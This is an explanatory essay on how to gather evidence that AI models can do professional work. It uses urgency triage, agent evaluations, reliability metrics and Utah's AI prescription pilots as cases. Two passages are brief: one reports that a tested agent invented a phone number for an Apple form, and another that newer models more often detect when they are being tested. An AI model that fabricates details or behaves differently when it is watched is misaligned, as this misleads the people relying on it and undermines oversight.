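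The further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs:

- If researchers measured exactly what the claim is about, they still have to show that the test covers the relevant cases and that the result holds in the intended setting.
- If they measured something else, they also have to show that it predicts what the claim is about.
- If nobody has data on that prediction, they can argue through a construct, for example from an exam score to medical reasoning and from medical reasoning to good diagnoses. Each step needs its own support, and AI research rarely has a tested theory connecting such abilities.

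### A worked case: sorting patients by urgency

Imagine a health service that wants a model on its website to advise people with new symptoms. "The model can safely sort patients by urgency" is too vague to test. A testable version might read:

> When adults describe a new symptom in their own words, this version of the model sends at least 99% of those who need emergency care to an emergency department. It sends no larger a share of the others there than the service's nurses do.

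The last condition rules out a model that sends everyone to the hospital. A single accuracy figure could hide the opposite fault, failing to detect real cases. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a condition that appears in 5% of medical notes. A program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate but misses every case.

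Suppose the only evidence is that the model answered 95% of licensing exam questions correctly. The table applies the five types of validity that Salaudeen and colleagues use.

| Type of validity | Question about the claim | What the exam score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the test cases cover the people who will use the service? | Many conditions, but nobody chose them to match these users |
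| Criterion | Do models with higher scores sort patients better? | Nothing by itself, since this takes data on both |
| Construct | Does the score reflect the judgment that sorting requires? | Evidence of medical knowledge, less of judgment when facts are missing |
| External | Does the result hold when patients describe their own symptoms? | Almost nothing, because the examiner has already selected the facts |
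| Consequential | What happens once people act on the advice? | Nothing |

A low exam score would be enough reason to reject the model, but a high score does not provide most of the evidence listed in the table. In the Oxford trial, people with access to a model chose care no better than the control group, which shows that the untested steps between exam performance and professional ability can fail.

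The 99% target also determines how large a study must be. If a model handles *n* emergencies without missing one, we can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 emergencies without a miss, or about 475 with one miss. If one patient in 20 is an emergency, a study would have to follow about 6,000 patients to include 300 emergencies.

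Salaudeen and colleagues say that a claim about medical triage needs stringent evidence and independent replication, while a claim about puzzle games needs less. They also want everyone with a stake in the decision to agree beforehand on how much risk they will accept. Otherwise, a developer could choose the 99% threshold after seeing the results.

### Study designs that could fill the gaps

| Design | What it can add | Main cost | What it can't show |
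|---|---|---|---|
| New or private questions | A score that doesn't depend on memorized answers | Experts' time to write and check them | Whether the model can do the job |
| Blind comparison of work products | Whether experts prefer the model's work | Experts to do the work and others to judge it (over $500,000 for GDPval) | What happens when someone uses the work |
| Uplift study | Whether people do better with the model | Often hundreds of participants and many months | What the model can do alone or with other users |
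| Long open-ended task | What an agent can achieve, and how it fails | From under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars per run, plus expert review | How often it would succeed |
| Staged deployment | How the model does with real customers | A professional's time on every early case | Rare harms, or what would have happened without the model |

For the triage claim, clinicians could write new cases and keep them private, but real records would be better. McKinney and colleagues recommend using consecutive patients so that the sample includes ambiguous cases as well as textbook ones. The model should see only what staff knew at the time. If the record of a patient with a possible blood infection already lists antibiotics, the model can infer the answer from them.

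The model and the service's nurses could then sort the same cases, and other clinicians could judge the decisions without knowing who made them. Blind grading removes prejudice for or against machines, but graders can still disagree with each other. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Blind review also doesn't stop a developer from submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the acceptances. A study of triage should therefore use several graders, report how often they agree, and include every case in its results.

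The next step could be a silent trial, in which the model sorts real patients but nobody sees its advice. This tests it on real descriptions of symptoms at no risk to patients, but can't show whether they would follow the advice. To learn that, the service would have to assign people at random to the model or to its usual phone line. McKinney and colleagues point out that choosing what to measure is difficult, because researchers can easily trace a wrong urgency level to the model, while deaths matter more but have many other causes.

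*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) also notes that newer models more often detect when someone is testing them. This weakens any test as evidence of how they will behave at work.

### Watching agents do long tasks

Triaging a patient takes minutes, but many professional projects take weeks. For these longer projects, Kapoor and colleagues recommend "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one long task in a real setting, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and read the record of what it did.

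They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, which can inflate scores. A capable agent can also fail a benchmark because a CAPTCHA blocked it from using a website.

In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get Apple to publish it. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking on Apple's decision. The agent also invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms, which was visible in the logs but would not have shown up in a pass/fail score. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so approval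 was only a rough measure of quality.

Kirgis and colleagues used a variant they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, spent less than half its budget, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it tried one of the questions.

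The authors may have graded harshly, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But the AI reviewers that the agent consulted while working never recommended acceptance either.

Success rates can't be estimated precisely from such small samples. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true rate as low as 5%, and two failures in two attempts are compatible with a rate as high as 78%. The descriptions of how the agents failed are more informative than the count. Larger samples are possible but expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 long AI research tasks for roughly $100,000, or about $400 per model and task. It also found that the agents were better at engineering than at independent research.

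### Measuring reliability separately

An employer can't tell from an average success rate which tasks an AI system will fail, or whether it will succeed at the same task tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether the system behaves the same way each time, whether it can handle small changes, whether it can signal when it is likely to be wrong, and how bad its failures are.

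For the first, they run each task several times and calculate

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of successful attempts, and then average over the tasks. Imagine two agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80% chance on every task, so its consistency is only 0.36. A manager can give the first agent the 80 tasks and keep the rest, but has to check everything the second one does. (With five attempts per task, as in the study, the second agent would typically score about 0.49, so the published figures somewhat flatter erratic agents.)

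Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two benchmarks. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period. The gains were moderate in simulated customer service and very small in a broader test of AI assistants. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Most models handled technical faults well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request.

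The results on confidence matter most for triage. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, but on the broader test it didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than before. A model that assigns 80% confidence to its answer for every patient, and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a nurse decide which patients to check.

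Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. But their practical advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. They suggest that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real use, with higher levels where nobody reviews its work. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic failures of a system that is safe 99% of the time.

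### Utah's staged pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. It can prescribe only topical treatments, Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of oversight:

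1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterward.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that the state does not endorse the technology. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, which gives it a reason to be careful. Auditors vetted by the state may receive anonymized data to validate the results, so the evidence need not come from Nolla alone.

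If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be almost 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, it could still be about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same number of cases would be far too few for triage. Among 500 patients there might be 25 emergencies, and a model that handled all 25 correctly could still miss up to 11% of emergencies.

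These limits are also valid only if the reviewer notices every error. Results also depend on how reviews are counted. An earlier Utah pilot tested a system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions but, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, may not issue new ones. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In 97% of cases, at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. But a second physician seems to have reviewed only cases where the first had not approved the renewal, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The 91% is therefore the fairer figure, though neither measures whether patients did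 well on the medicine.

### When the evidence arrives too late

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that careful studies are so slow that a hospital waiting for a trial of the newest model would never buy one. The Oxford trial's models were long outdated when its results appeared in 2026. Kirgis and colleagues worked much faster, but by November 2026 even the models they planned to test next had successors.

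This is a good reason not to treat an old failure as proof that current models would fail. Such studies are still worth doing, partly because some findings stay relevant longer than others. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms whichever model they use, and reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Researchers can also rerun a study's design on newer models. A shadow evaluation, for example, needs only a new unpublished paper and willing authors. Staged deployment produces evidence about the model in use, as long as the developer doesn't replace it halfway through.

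### What cheap benchmarks are good for

People who use benchmarks at work already seem to treat them as one piece of evidence among several. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy. All used benchmarks to compare models. Academic researchers often accepted a better score as enough evidence of progress, but those in product and policy often found benchmarks inadequate for important decisions, even when they had built the benchmarks themselves.

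Low scores carried more weight than high ones. A poor result, which one research engineer called a "hammer blow", could stop a model's release, but a good result didn't guarantee that a company would release it. A software developer, however, had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide either way. The study interviewed so few people, some of them recruited through professional networks and social media, that it can't establish how common either experience is.

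One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is a poor guide to which of two people is healthier. Benchmarks are valuable for tracking a model in the same way. Hardy and colleagues heard of cases where a falling score led developers to find a mistake and undo a change. Benchmarks are also inexpensive enough to run after every update, unlike trials.

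In Koyejo's terms, this uses the score as a compass and relies on other evidence for the certificate. The health service could use a benchmark to drop weak models and put only the best two or three through a silent trial. When a new version of the chosen model comes out, the service could run both versions on the same private set of emergencies. If the new version misses more of them, the service should keep the old one. Otherwise, it could start using the new version under full review by nurses without first repeating the whole trial. This shortcut depends on evidence that scores on the private set track what happens to patients, so the service would have to collect both scores and patient outcomes during the original trial.
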